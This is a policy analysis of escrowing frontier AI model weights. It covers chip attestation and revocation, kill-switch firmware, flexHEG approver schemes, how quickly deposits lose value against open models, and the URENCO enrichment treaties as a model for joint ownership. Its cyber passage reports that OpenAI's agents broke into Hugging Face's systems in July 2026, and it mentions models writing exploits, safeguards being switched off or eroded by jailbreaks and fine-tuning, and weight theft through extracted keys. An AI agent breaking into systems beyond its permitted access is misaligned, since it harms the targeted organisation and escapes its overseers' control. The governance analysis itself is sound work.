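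A refusal doesn't necessarily stop a model at once, because a machine that already has the decryption key can keep running until it restarts and needs the key again. Kimi K3 would need three machines with eight NVIDIA H200 chips each. If each machine restarts at random about once a month and then can't pass attestation, half of all copies would stop within about a week, because each copy needs all three of its machines. If the custodian requires a new attestation every day, all copies would stop within a day.

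The required security level is a subtler source of control. When someone finds a flaw in a processor's protections, Intel publishes an update and changes its records so that verifiers can see which machines have installed it. Intel warns that even a machine with all the updates may not count as "UpToDate", since some configurations are less secure than others. The practice is sensible, and a supplier would insist on it, but it means that a chip can lose its "UpToDate" status even if its owner changes nothing. Only firmware signed by the maker will restore that status.

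The new firmware could also contain a kill switch. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it may be possible to modify the firmware of existing AI chips so that they stop working without occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator. A recipient that bought a chip without a kill switch could refuse an update that added one, but the chip would then fall below the required security level and lose attestation.

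### What a verifier can do offline

Most of the checks are calculations that a custodian with stored certificates and reference values can do without contacting anyone. It can verify the chip's signature, confirm that the random number is the one it sent, and compare the measurements with the reference values. The custodian needs information from the maker to learn about recent revocations and to check new versions of the firmware or driver.

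Customers who use NVIDIA's "local" or "customer-managed" attestation tools still depend on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a tool that compares attestation values on the customer's own machine but gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's cloud services. NVIDIA discourages customers from running this verifier by itself in production. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises, for sites that are cut off from the internet or must keep their data in the country. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

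Intel's current method lets customers build their own attestation service from open-source software, so no Intel server has to check each report. But Intel still issues the processors' certificates, the lists of revoked certificates and the data on security levels, all under its terms of use. Customers can store these too, but only until they expire. Jun Kimura of the company Datachain asked on Intel's support forum whether a new signing certificate would arrive before the old one expired on 21 May 2025, because his company's system strictly enforced expiry dates. An Intel employee replied that Intel had issued one that day. Datachain's service could have stopped if Intel had been late, even though nobody was trying to cut it off.

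NVIDIA's systems have also caused problems for honest customers. To keep some chips in use, the company permanently disabled faulty memory channels, which changed the chips' measurements. Older drivers didn't recognise the repair, so the chips could fail attestation even though NVIDIA said there was no security problem. In August 2025 the company changed how customers log in to the certificate service, and according to NVIDIA's *Releases* the new method did not work with older versions of its client software.

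A custodian can at least tell some of these failures apart. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the verifier could fetch the reference values and whether the measurements matched them, so the release rules can treat an unreachable service differently from a machine that appears to have been altered. Ukrainian soldiers had no such information when their Starlink terminals stopped working in 2022.

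### Intel's retired attestation service

Intel's older attestation method relied on a web service that the company ran. A customer sent a report from a processor, and Intel checked whether the report was genuine. The method served selected personal computers and some of Intel's smaller server processors.

Intel shut down every version of this service on 2 April 2025. Many of the products that used it were no longer supported, and Intel chose to focus on newer ones. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* set the date in advance, and the company had been restricting access to the test version of the service since September 2024. It offered two replacements, a newer online service and the method that customers can run themselves.

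This was an ordinary business decision, and Intel handled it responsibly. Even so, changing their software was not enough for some owners, because the self-run method needs a hardware feature that, according to Intel, only supported platforms have. The processors still worked after 2 April, but their owners could no longer use Intel's service to prove to others that the protections were in place. That would hardly matter for ordinary software, but a protected model can't start without such proof.

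Intel is also retiring parts of the replacement. It had planned to end two older versions of the interface that supplies its certificates by 31 October 2025, but extended the deadline to 30 April 2026, according to a forum notice by Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*. A state planning to use a model for ten years should expect several changes of this kind, each requiring the maker's cooperation. If sanctions forbid that cooperation, a routine retirement will cut the state off even if nobody orders it.

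### How the supplier can lose

Published research shows that people with physical access to a machine can defeat some of these protections. The recipient has constant physical access in this arrangement, since it owns the building and employs the technicians. The supplier may therefore lose the weights to the recipient. The recipient may also lose access to the model if a chip maker withdraws its approval.

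The two failures can have the same cause. Suppose researchers publish a new way to extract keys from a widely used chip. A dishonest recipient may already have used the flaw to copy the weights. A careful supplier will want the custodians to stop releasing keys to that model of chip until the flaw is fixed. If the flaw is in the hardware, there may be no fix, and an honest recipient will lose access until it can buy new machines.

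Guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals can help the supplier, particularly if international inspectors control them. But this would put foreigners in a data centre that the recipient built partly to avoid foreign control.

### Partial remedies

The cheapest protection is to prepare for local verification. Before the model goes into service, the custodians can store the certificates and reference values for every approved version and practise running the checks themselves. They should also run and restart the system for several weeks without the makers' services. Local verification works well as long as nobody needs to change the software.

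Longer-lived certificates and status answers give the recipient more time. If the custodians accept a certificate status up to 90 days old, the recipient has up to three months to react to a refusal by NVIDIA. But a thief who has extracted a chip's key could also use it for up to three months after NVIDIA revoked the certificate. The added risk falls mainly on models that the supplier deposits during those three months, because a thief needs only one successful session to copy the weights and would probably have copied earlier models before NVIDIA noticed.

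Additional roots of trust could end the custodians' dependence on the maker's certificates. When a chip is delivered, the custodians could check it against NVIDIA's certificate one last time, record its public key and issue their own certificate. If NVIDIA later revoked its certificate, they could examine the reason and decide whether to follow. They would have good reason to follow a revocation after a published security flaw, but revoking every chip in one country on the day its government quarrelled with Washington would look political. A second root helps only if approval from either root is enough, because requiring both would give the recipient two ways to lose access instead of one.

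The chip will still accept only firmware signed by its maker, because the maker's public key is built into the hardware. A future chip could instead require signatures from several states, using the same k-of-n principle as a shared decryption key. That would prevent the maker, or its home government, from forcing through a harmful update alone. But if the maker stopped work on the firmware, the states would need its source code, the legal right to change it and engineers who understood it to write updates themselves.

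They would also need hardware that outsiders can inspect, since a signature rule is useless if the chip has a hidden way to bypass it. The makers would have to publish the relevant parts of the design, and inspectors would have to dismantle chips taken at random from the production line to check that they match it. Current AI chips are largely proprietary, so this remedy is the most demanding for the makers.

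### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

One proposal, based on an idea by the researcher David Dalrymple, combines most of these remedies. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, presented an early version. A three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, developed it further in April 2025.

The design puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, record what the AI chip is doing and block forbidden work. The guarantee processor's design would be open for anyone to examine. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want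 this response to be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A false alarm could still destroy an honest owner's expensive chip.

The most useful function for an access guarantee is controlled deployment, in which the developer encrypts the weights so that only particular flexHEG devices can decrypt them. Those devices run the model only with its safeguards in place.

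The devices could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to train a model above a certain size. Whoever controls changes to those rules then has much of the power that the chip maker has today. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests giving it to a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. The basic arrangement has three parts:

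- Every approver has to sign a new version of the rules, so any one of them can veto it.
- Each version expires after a fixed time, for example three months, and a device whose version has expired locks down.
- A majority of the approvers can extend the current version if they can't all agree on a new one.

With five approvers, one can block a new rule, and three can keep the existing rules in force. But three can also refuse an extension, and then every device locks down within three months. The number of approvers needed for an extension matters more to a recipient than the veto, because a recipient can keep using its chips under old rules but can't use them once they lock.

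If three approvers refused an extension, their own chips would lock along with everyone else's, which should deter them. The US government faced no comparable loss from the June order. An approver that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips would not be deterred in this way, because its chips would keep working. If every renewal needed all five signatures, it could withhold its own and be the only one with working machines. Letting a majority grant extensions prevents this, because the approver would need two of the other four to refuse as well. It could still veto new rules alone, and might then remain the only state not bound by the existing ones.

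Letting a single approver extend the rules would remove the risk of a lockdown by a hostile majority, because a recipient that is itself an approver could keep its chips running indefinitely. But any approver could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. The report suggests that devices could prove which version of the rules they are running, or that the approvers' signing devices could refuse to sign conflicting versions. It leaves the details of these signing devices to further research. A government can also always claim that some of its chips are missing and so can't be checked.

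Operating licences allow a more selective cutoff. A device that needs a fresh licence every few months can be shut down remotely by withholding the next one. This works even without an internet connection, because someone can carry the licence to the data centre. The risk of a cutoff depends heavily on how many states must agree to a renewal. Suppose each of five states would refuse a renewal with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A device that needs licences from all five would stop at 67 percent of renewals, while one that needs a licence from any one of them would stop at about one in 3,000. Joint pressure on all five would make a stoppage more likely in the second case, as it does for custodians of a key.

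An international council may be fairer than one company or government, but it could still cut off the recipient's use of its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop large-scale AI training, lists among its verification tools a way for an executive council to disable chips remotely if it can't verify that their owners are complying.

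### Rights that no update can remove

The best protection for a recipient in these proposals is a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that a device still permits if its licence or rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips, or permanently allow inference on a particular model with particular safeguards. A recipient whose main model was permanently allowed could keep using it for as long as the hardware lasted, even if every approver turned against the recipient.

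A supplier would have good reason to object, because people may discover only after years of use that a model can help with some kind of attack, and by then nobody could withdraw the permission. The baseline software would also have to be nearly perfect from the start, because the approvers could not force owners to install fixes. Petrie and Aarne add that the minimum is hard to choose, since permitting too much would make the other rules ineffective and permitting too little would barely help the owner.

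Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. Devices would enforce agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to anyone. The first rules would limit what later rules could demand, so governments could never add a requirement to report back. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define a backdoor or a kill switch so precisely that the chip could recognise one in a future update. They would also have to get the permanent layer of software right at the first attempt.

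They also warn that a chip can't distinguish an owner who is looking for a software flaw to repair it from one who wants to exploit it. Early devices would need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations. States that can produce chips could gradually leave the agreement by making ordinary ones. The whole system could be abused, and they expect governments to accept it only if those governments come to see AI as comparably dangerous to nuclear technology. They describe the individual mechanisms as rough sketches and are not sure that all of them would be feasible or even desirable.

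The technology is at an early stage. IFP, an American think tank, published a call for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then finish the design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, still classed on-chip metering and hardware off switches as research and development, and named flexHEG-based verification as one of four priorities for investment.

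Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They thought a team could fit existing machines with tamper-evident enclosures, which reveal interference but don't prevent it, within one to three years. For guarantee processors built into new chips, they estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a maker starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development. A maker that had started in April 2025, when the report was written, would reach that point between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

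## Why a single transfer of weights loses its value

Even a permanent right to run one model would lose much of its value as other developers released better ones, although running the model never uses up its weights. Other supplies don't age this way. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a tonne in storage will yield as much energy in ten years as it would today. Computing time can't be stored, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost.

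A model's absolute usefulness, meaning what it can do for its owner, hardly changes over time. If it can summarise a medical file in 2026, it will still be able to do so in 2030. Published weights also give users a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). That matters to a hospital that has spent months testing one version. But a model's competitive usefulness depends on what rivals and attackers have, so it can fall steeply while the weights stay the same.

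### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent trend at about 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months after GPT-5, scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5.

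The lead also changes often. In Epoch's table, at least six models took the top score between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the latter in April 2026, or about one every six weeks. Most of these steps were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the exact order is doubtful. But the lead passed back and forth between OpenAI and Google, and by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recipient whose escrow agreement covers only one company may find that the best model is held under someone else's agreement, or is not in escrow at all.

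### How far behind the free models are

A recipient that loses access can still download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy. The escrowed model is therefore valuable only for what it offers beyond the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5 percent of re-estimates from resampled test results. Requiring the open model to have a higher score outright raises the gap to six months. That looks like the better estimate, because the average difference in score was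 8 points, and at the recent rate the best models take six to seven months to improve by that much.

Epoch warns that the true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, was about two months behind on its developer's own figures. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included non-public tests and found a lag of about eight months. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. As an American agency, CAISI may have an interest in finding an American lead, but it says it chose its tests before seeing the results.

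Newer estimates still differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. In September, Mozilla had estimated that Chinese models lagged by three to six months. A few weeks before Raschka's figure, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to nine months because the United States had tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) harder. The nine-month figure is a projection, while Raschka measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. A negotiator should plan for a lag of three to nine months.

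### What an old deposit adds

Suppose open models trail the frontier by *ℓ* months, and the escrowed model was at the frontier *a* months ago. Open models will match the escrowed model in *ℓ* − *a* months, or will already have done so if *a* is larger than *ℓ*.

| Age of the deposit at cutoff | Lead left if open models trail by 3 months | By 4 months | By 6 months | By 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
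| 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | None | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | None | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | None | None | None | None |

If a supplier deposits weights once a year and open models trail by four months, the model in escrow is better than the open ones for only a third of the year. Even a model deposited on the day of the cutoff keeps its lead for only four months, and the recipient loses part of that time to filing its claim and installing the model. Leicht (2026) makes a similar point in *The Moonshot* about countries that might build their own frontier model, writing that getting one "helps for about three months".

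In the bargain described at the start, the free models also set a floor under L, the value of what the recipient has left after a cutoff. Escrowed weights raise L above that floor only by the value of their temporary lead over the free models.

### When the deposit keeps its lead for longer

A model can lag much further behind in one field than it does on average. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3 finished just behind the best closed models on many tests in July 2026. The same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models managed to run code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the strongest models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, against 17 for Kimi K3.

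The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these results apply more to a deposit like Mythos 5 than to what ordinary customers could use. Such a deposit would have kept its lead for longer than the general figures suggest. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview, an earlier model in that line, a major advance in writing attacks. In October, the best open model for cyber work matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much progress happened in that time. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now". The models that would keep their lead longest are also the ones that a supplier's government would least want stored abroad.

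The lead also lasts longer if the recipient won't use the best free model. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a government may refuse to run them on tax or defence records, since nobody can reliably rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes two American alternatives released in October 2026, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in November. But Raschka puts Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a recipient that would accept Ergo but no Chinese model, a fresh deposit would keep its lead almost three months longer.

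Open models also stay close to the frontier only while somebody keeps publishing them. Some in Epoch AI's table, such as Google's Gemma 4, have licences that restrict their use. Alibaba published the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but the table lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. If other Chinese companies also withheld weights, old deposits would hold their value for longer. Leicht expects followers to fall further behind if Washington reserves the best models for itself and a few buyers, because outsiders could then neither distil those models nor observe what they can do. A deposit would then be worth more, but a recipient would be much less likely to get a new one.

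### Translation, records and cyber defence

In some work, a model doesn't have to keep up with rivals' models to stay useful. One that translates court documents accurately will still do so after a rival country buys a better one. It won't know about new laws, but staff can include the text in their request. Even in faster-moving fields, models behind the frontier can do valuable work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) considers the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. According to PYMNTS, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

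A recipient with mostly this kind of work could use an old deposit for years. It could also use a free model, so escrow is often least necessary for the work where an old model stays useful longest. The exceptions are systems that the recipient has already built and tested around the deposited model, because switching would mean testing them again.

A transferred model loses its value for cyber defence much faster. When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. According to Epoch AI, by late October GLM 5.3 had built attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached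 users. If a defender's model can't find the flaws that such attackers will exploit, the defender has to install fixes faster or accept more break-ins.

An older or weaker model can still help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his company did use one to fight off a real attack. The incident supports keeping an old model as one tool among several.

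### The software and machines around the model

The software that runs an escrowed model needs security fixes too. If the supplier sends fixes to its other customers but withholds them from the recipient, attackers can study each fix to find the weakness in the recipient's copy. Keeping the source code secret gives little protection. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and in eight cases the model built an attack that took full control of the machine. A recipient is safer with open-source inference software, because it can apply public fixes without anyone's permission and write its own.

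The safeguards also become less effective, since people keep finding new jailbreaks and nobody updates the classifiers meant to stop them. Chips fail, and their replacements may need drivers that the old inference code doesn't support. Spare machines and engineers who can adapt the code cost money every year, even as the model falls behind newer ones.

Running a large old model can also become a poor use of hardware. AISI compared the advertised prices of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. Advertised prices include the seller's profit, so the recipient's costs would differ. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or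 less. If that continues, a ministry could soon be using racks of expensive chips for work that a good desktop computer could do.

### Terms for keeping a deposit fresh

The contract can require a deposit with every release. OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came on average 52 days apart, so a custodian that needed a month to test each one would be testing more than half the time. The requirement should cover every model that any outside customer can use. Otherwise the company could deposit only its general products and withhold a model like Mythos 5 that it offers to a few selected customers. Even under this rule, the company could avoid depositing its best model by keeping it in-house.

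A maximum permitted lag is a useful second safeguard, and the parties should measure it in days because age is easier to prove than capability, even though capability matters more. Epoch's range for GPT-5's capability score runs from 146 to 158, which is about nine months of progress at the recent rate, so the parties would often dispute whether a deposit met a rule that it trail by at most five points. The permitted lag plus the time needed to get the model running must be shorter than the lag of open-weight models. If open models trail by three months and release and installation take one, the recipient gains nothing from a deposit that is two months old.

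The recipient should also have the right to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of data. The recipient could then teach it a local language or an agency's procedures, which would keep it useful for longer. But fine-tuning is unlikely to bring the model level with newer ones in general ability. It can also damage the safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that users can do this by accident. A supplier that insists on running the weights only inside protected chips would need to allow training there too.

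Training knowledge is the only one of these benefits that could let a recipient produce a better model after the supplier stops helping. The supplier could teach the recipient's engineers how it prepares data and trains its models. But the recipient may have been promised access in exchange for limiting such work. Knowledge alone would also not be enough. Leicht guesses that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier, more than half of it for chips and data centres, and he warns that his figures may be far off. It is more realistic for the supplier to teach the recipient to secure, fine-tune and compress the deposited model, but not to train a new one from scratch.

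### Why refreshing brings dependence back

The supplier must act again for every new deposit, and sending weights abroad may require a new export licence. A government that orders a cutoff can therefore stop the deposits the same day. The contract could treat a missed deposit as a release trigger, but the custodian could release only the previous model.

A supplier state could also apply pressure quietly by holding back deposits. Switching off a service attracts press coverage, as Washington learned in June 2026, but nothing stops working the day a deposit is missed. The company can blame testing delays, and the recipient may hesitate to start a dispute over a model it isn't using yet. Custodians should therefore publish the date of each deposit and automatically report any that are late.

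Leicht's objection to "fast-followers", companies that stay a few months behind the frontier, also applies to escrow. He argues that if the United States withholds the best models, a second-best one won't make up for the loss, and if it doesn't, countries might as well import. This is persuasive for a long and hostile cutoff. But Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and a month-old copy would have served most users well for that long, if they could lawfully have run it. With regular deposits, a recipient gets some months to find a replacement after a cutoff. An office can do a lot in that time, but a country that wants to build its own frontier model will barely have started.

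### If frontier development slowed or stopped

A slowdown at the frontier would keep a deposit closer to the best models, but its lead over open models depends on how fast those improve. If frontier progress fell to 7 points a year, a year-old deposit would trail the best models by 7 points instead of 14 or 15. But if open models kept gaining 14 points a year, a deposit that started 8 points ahead of them would lose its lead in about seven months, even if the leading companies stopped work altogether. A slowdown that also held back open models would preserve the deposit's value on both measures.

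A capability cap on every developer would do the most to preserve the value of a single transfer. Deposited weights at the cap would match the best lawful model for as long as the cap held, so one transfer could remain useful for years, given working hardware and security fixes. Open models would eventually reach the same level, unless states also banned the release of weights near the cap. Escrow would therefore be much better suited to an agreement in which all states accept limits than to one in which only the recipients do.

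A cap would still leave the recipient exposed to cheating, because a state that secretly trained a model above it would have a better model than any on deposit. The cap might also end after a few years, and the old deposits would then immediately start to fall behind. The contract should therefore suspend the duty to refresh the deposits while a cap is in force and restore it on the day the cap is lifted.

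## URENCO and joint ownership of computing capacity

A recipient that needs new weights every few months depends on a supplier that can stop sending them. The recipient could instead own part of the organisation that produces them. URENCO, a company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, has worked on this principle since 1971. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands supervise it jointly under a treaty, and by 2012 it supplied nearly 30 percent of the world market, according to Hibbs and Rengifo's *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (2013).

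### Why an enrichment plant is sensitive

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors need for a chain reaction. In fuel for a typical nuclear power station, the proportion is 3 to 5 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises it only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many of them in sequence.

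The same machines can make uranium for bombs, usually enriched to about 90 percent. By the industry's standard measure of effort, enriching natural uranium to 4.5 percent takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A country can avoid relying on foreign sellers for fuel by building its own plant, but the plant also brings it close to a weapon. Joint ownership gives several countries a secure supply and lets each watch the others.

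### What the Treaty of Almelo gives each partner

The three governments signed their treaty in Almelo, the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970. Its text, in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each state to an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each state, supervises the companies, which must carry out its directives. It takes every decision by unanimous vote, and decides where major plants go, who may own the companies, and whether technology, equipment or enriched material may leave the three countries.

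The treaty also requires the companies to do their best to fill every order from customers in the partner countries, even if they have to build more capacity. They must fill the order if the customer's country covers any extra cost that the companies and the other partners won't pay. A partner willing to pay therefore can't be refused on the ground that the plant is full.

In return, the partners may not use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. They must make sure the technology doesn't help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them, and the joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. The treaty relies on inspections by Euratom, the European nuclear authority, and by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, where a partner has an agreement with it.

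Since the treaty's tenth year, any partner has been free to leave on one year's notice, but the limits on weapons and the duty of secrecy still bind it after it leaves. A year is far more warning than Anthropic's customers had in June 2026. The treaty is weaker on disputes. Those the governments can't settle go to arbitration, but a partner can block arbitration by objecting on security grounds, and the most serious disputes over enrichment are likely to involve security.

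### Centrifuges that their users may not open

Later treaties brought in the United States and France. The 1992 Treaty of Washington allowed a URENCO plant in New Mexico, which began operating in 2010. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff gave France a share in making the centrifuges. URENCO moved its centrifuge knowledge into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and sold half of the firm to the French nuclear company Areva. URENCO and Areva still competed to sell enrichment. The French company Orano now holds Areva's half of ETC.

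Plants that use ETC's centrifuges are, in principle, "black boxes". The operator feeds in uranium and collects the product but has no access to the technology inside. Hibbs and Rengifo mention a few exceptions for safety regulators and people who assemble the machines. Owning shares in ETC doesn't give access to classified information either. France can therefore use its centrifuges but is not meant to be able to copy them, and the United States may not open the machines in a plant on its own soil.

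The Treaty of Cardiff makes this dependence easier to accept. Its text, in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), provides that nothing in the agreement may hinder the two owners' entitlement to centrifuges "in such quantities as they certify is necessary" for their enrichment work. ETC also may not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. A state running a foreign model inside protected chips would know just as little about what was inside, but no chip maker has promised it replacements on such terms.

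### Brazil's fuel and the Dutch veto

In 1975 West Germany agreed to help Brazil build eight reactors and the industry to fuel them. Brazil wanted URENCO's centrifuges, but Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the transfer, according to Bandarra's *From Bonn with love* (2021). West Germany instead offered its own experimental enrichment method, and Brazil counted on fuel from URENCO until that method worked. West Germany couldn't supply this fuel alone, because URENCO enriched uranium in Britain and the Netherlands and assembled the centrifuges in West Germany.

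Britain was easier to persuade once Brazil had accepted IAEA inspections. The Dutch government at first refused to approve the fuel unless Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It argued that even with inspections, Brazil could extract plutonium from used fuel and make a crude bomb. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States opposed the deal and had no vote on it, but could still influence the decision because the Dutch worried that it might retaliate against their plant at Almelo.

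In December 1977 the Dutch government accepted a compromise on storing the plutonium, but its parliament rejected it weeks later and demanded firmer terms before the first deliveries in 1981. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) reported that Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil whatever the Dutch decided. It forecast that they would move towards doing so by themselves, which could have destroyed the consortium. Some West German businessmen hoped for an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, in West Germany. When a British member of parliament asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether he would veto the exports, Benn replied, "There is no need for a veto," according to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates.

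The partners settled the matter in September 1978. Tractatenblad (1978), the Dutch treaty series, includes letters that apply an existing safeguards agreement between Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA to uranium enriched in the Netherlands. Bandarra adds that the plutonium was to stay in Brazil under West German supervision, and that the Dutch and British would have access on request.

The Dutch veto delayed the supply and won some extra safeguards, but it was weaker in practice than on paper because the other two partners could threaten to carry on without the Netherlands. Brazil had to wait for a vote in a foreign parliament even though it had a signed contract. Its navy was also developing centrifuges in a secret programme, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil could enrich uranium itself.

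### The theft by A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the centrifuge project in the early 1970s. He copied designs, including German ones he had helped translate, and took them to Pakistan at the end of 1975. Hibbs and Rengifo write that the stolen technology ended up in secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran.

The Joint Committee's control over exports could not stop Khan, because he stole the technology. A purely national programme can also have a spy in it, but because the partners shared their work, carelessness in one country exposed the secrets of another. By the mid-1990s the partners had a common system for protecting information, with support from their counterintelligence services. The theft also made the Dutch more cautious about sharing the technology, and their parliament debated the Treaty of Cardiff for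 two years, while Germany and Britain ratified it quickly.

### Britain's request for military help

On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that the British government had asked for its support in making reactor fuel "for defence purposes". British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making its own in 1962 and has since depended on the United States, but future American supply now looks uncertain. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) links the request to this uncertainty. On that account, Britain, a part-owner of one of the world's largest enrichment companies, was itself trying to avoid a cutoff.

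The Panel concludes that the treaties leave Britain room to build a separate plant for the navy. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs but doesn't mention submarine engines. It also forbids the partners to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but a military plant wouldn't be commercial. Neither supervising committee has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member. The other partners could still block a sale of centrifuges to Britain by telling their representatives in ETC to vote against it, and the supply guarantee in the Treaty of Cardiff wouldn't apply to a military plant.

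They seem unlikely to do so. The Dutch government told its parliament the same day that URENCO had to cooperate and that the British plan contributed to allied security. Germany had not commented publicly when the Panel wrote, and the Panel thought a French objection extremely unlikely.

This case exposes a weakness in the partners' 1970 rules, which restricted what the joint companies may produce more tightly than what a nuclear-armed member may do with the technology on its own. An AI consortium could make the same mistake if it banned cyberattacks launched from its shared data centres but let each member take a copy of the weights to use elsewhere. Its treaty would need to cover every use members make of the weights and training methods, including military use.

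### Partners and customers

A partner in URENCO has a share in the company, a vote on its rules and a claim on its output. Each of the three partner countries now also has a plant on its territory. A customer outside the partnership has only a contract, and any of the three governments can hold up exports to it. By February 1980, nearly ten years after the treaty, URENCO had supplied only power companies in the three partner countries, according to Hansard (1980).

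A larger partnership can make the customer's position worse. Suppose each partner has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a particular customer, independently of the others. If exports need unanimous consent, the chance of approval is 86 percent with three partners but only 60 percent with ten. Other voting rules can reduce this problem. Unanimity strengthens a partner's position, however, because the others can't change the rules without its consent.

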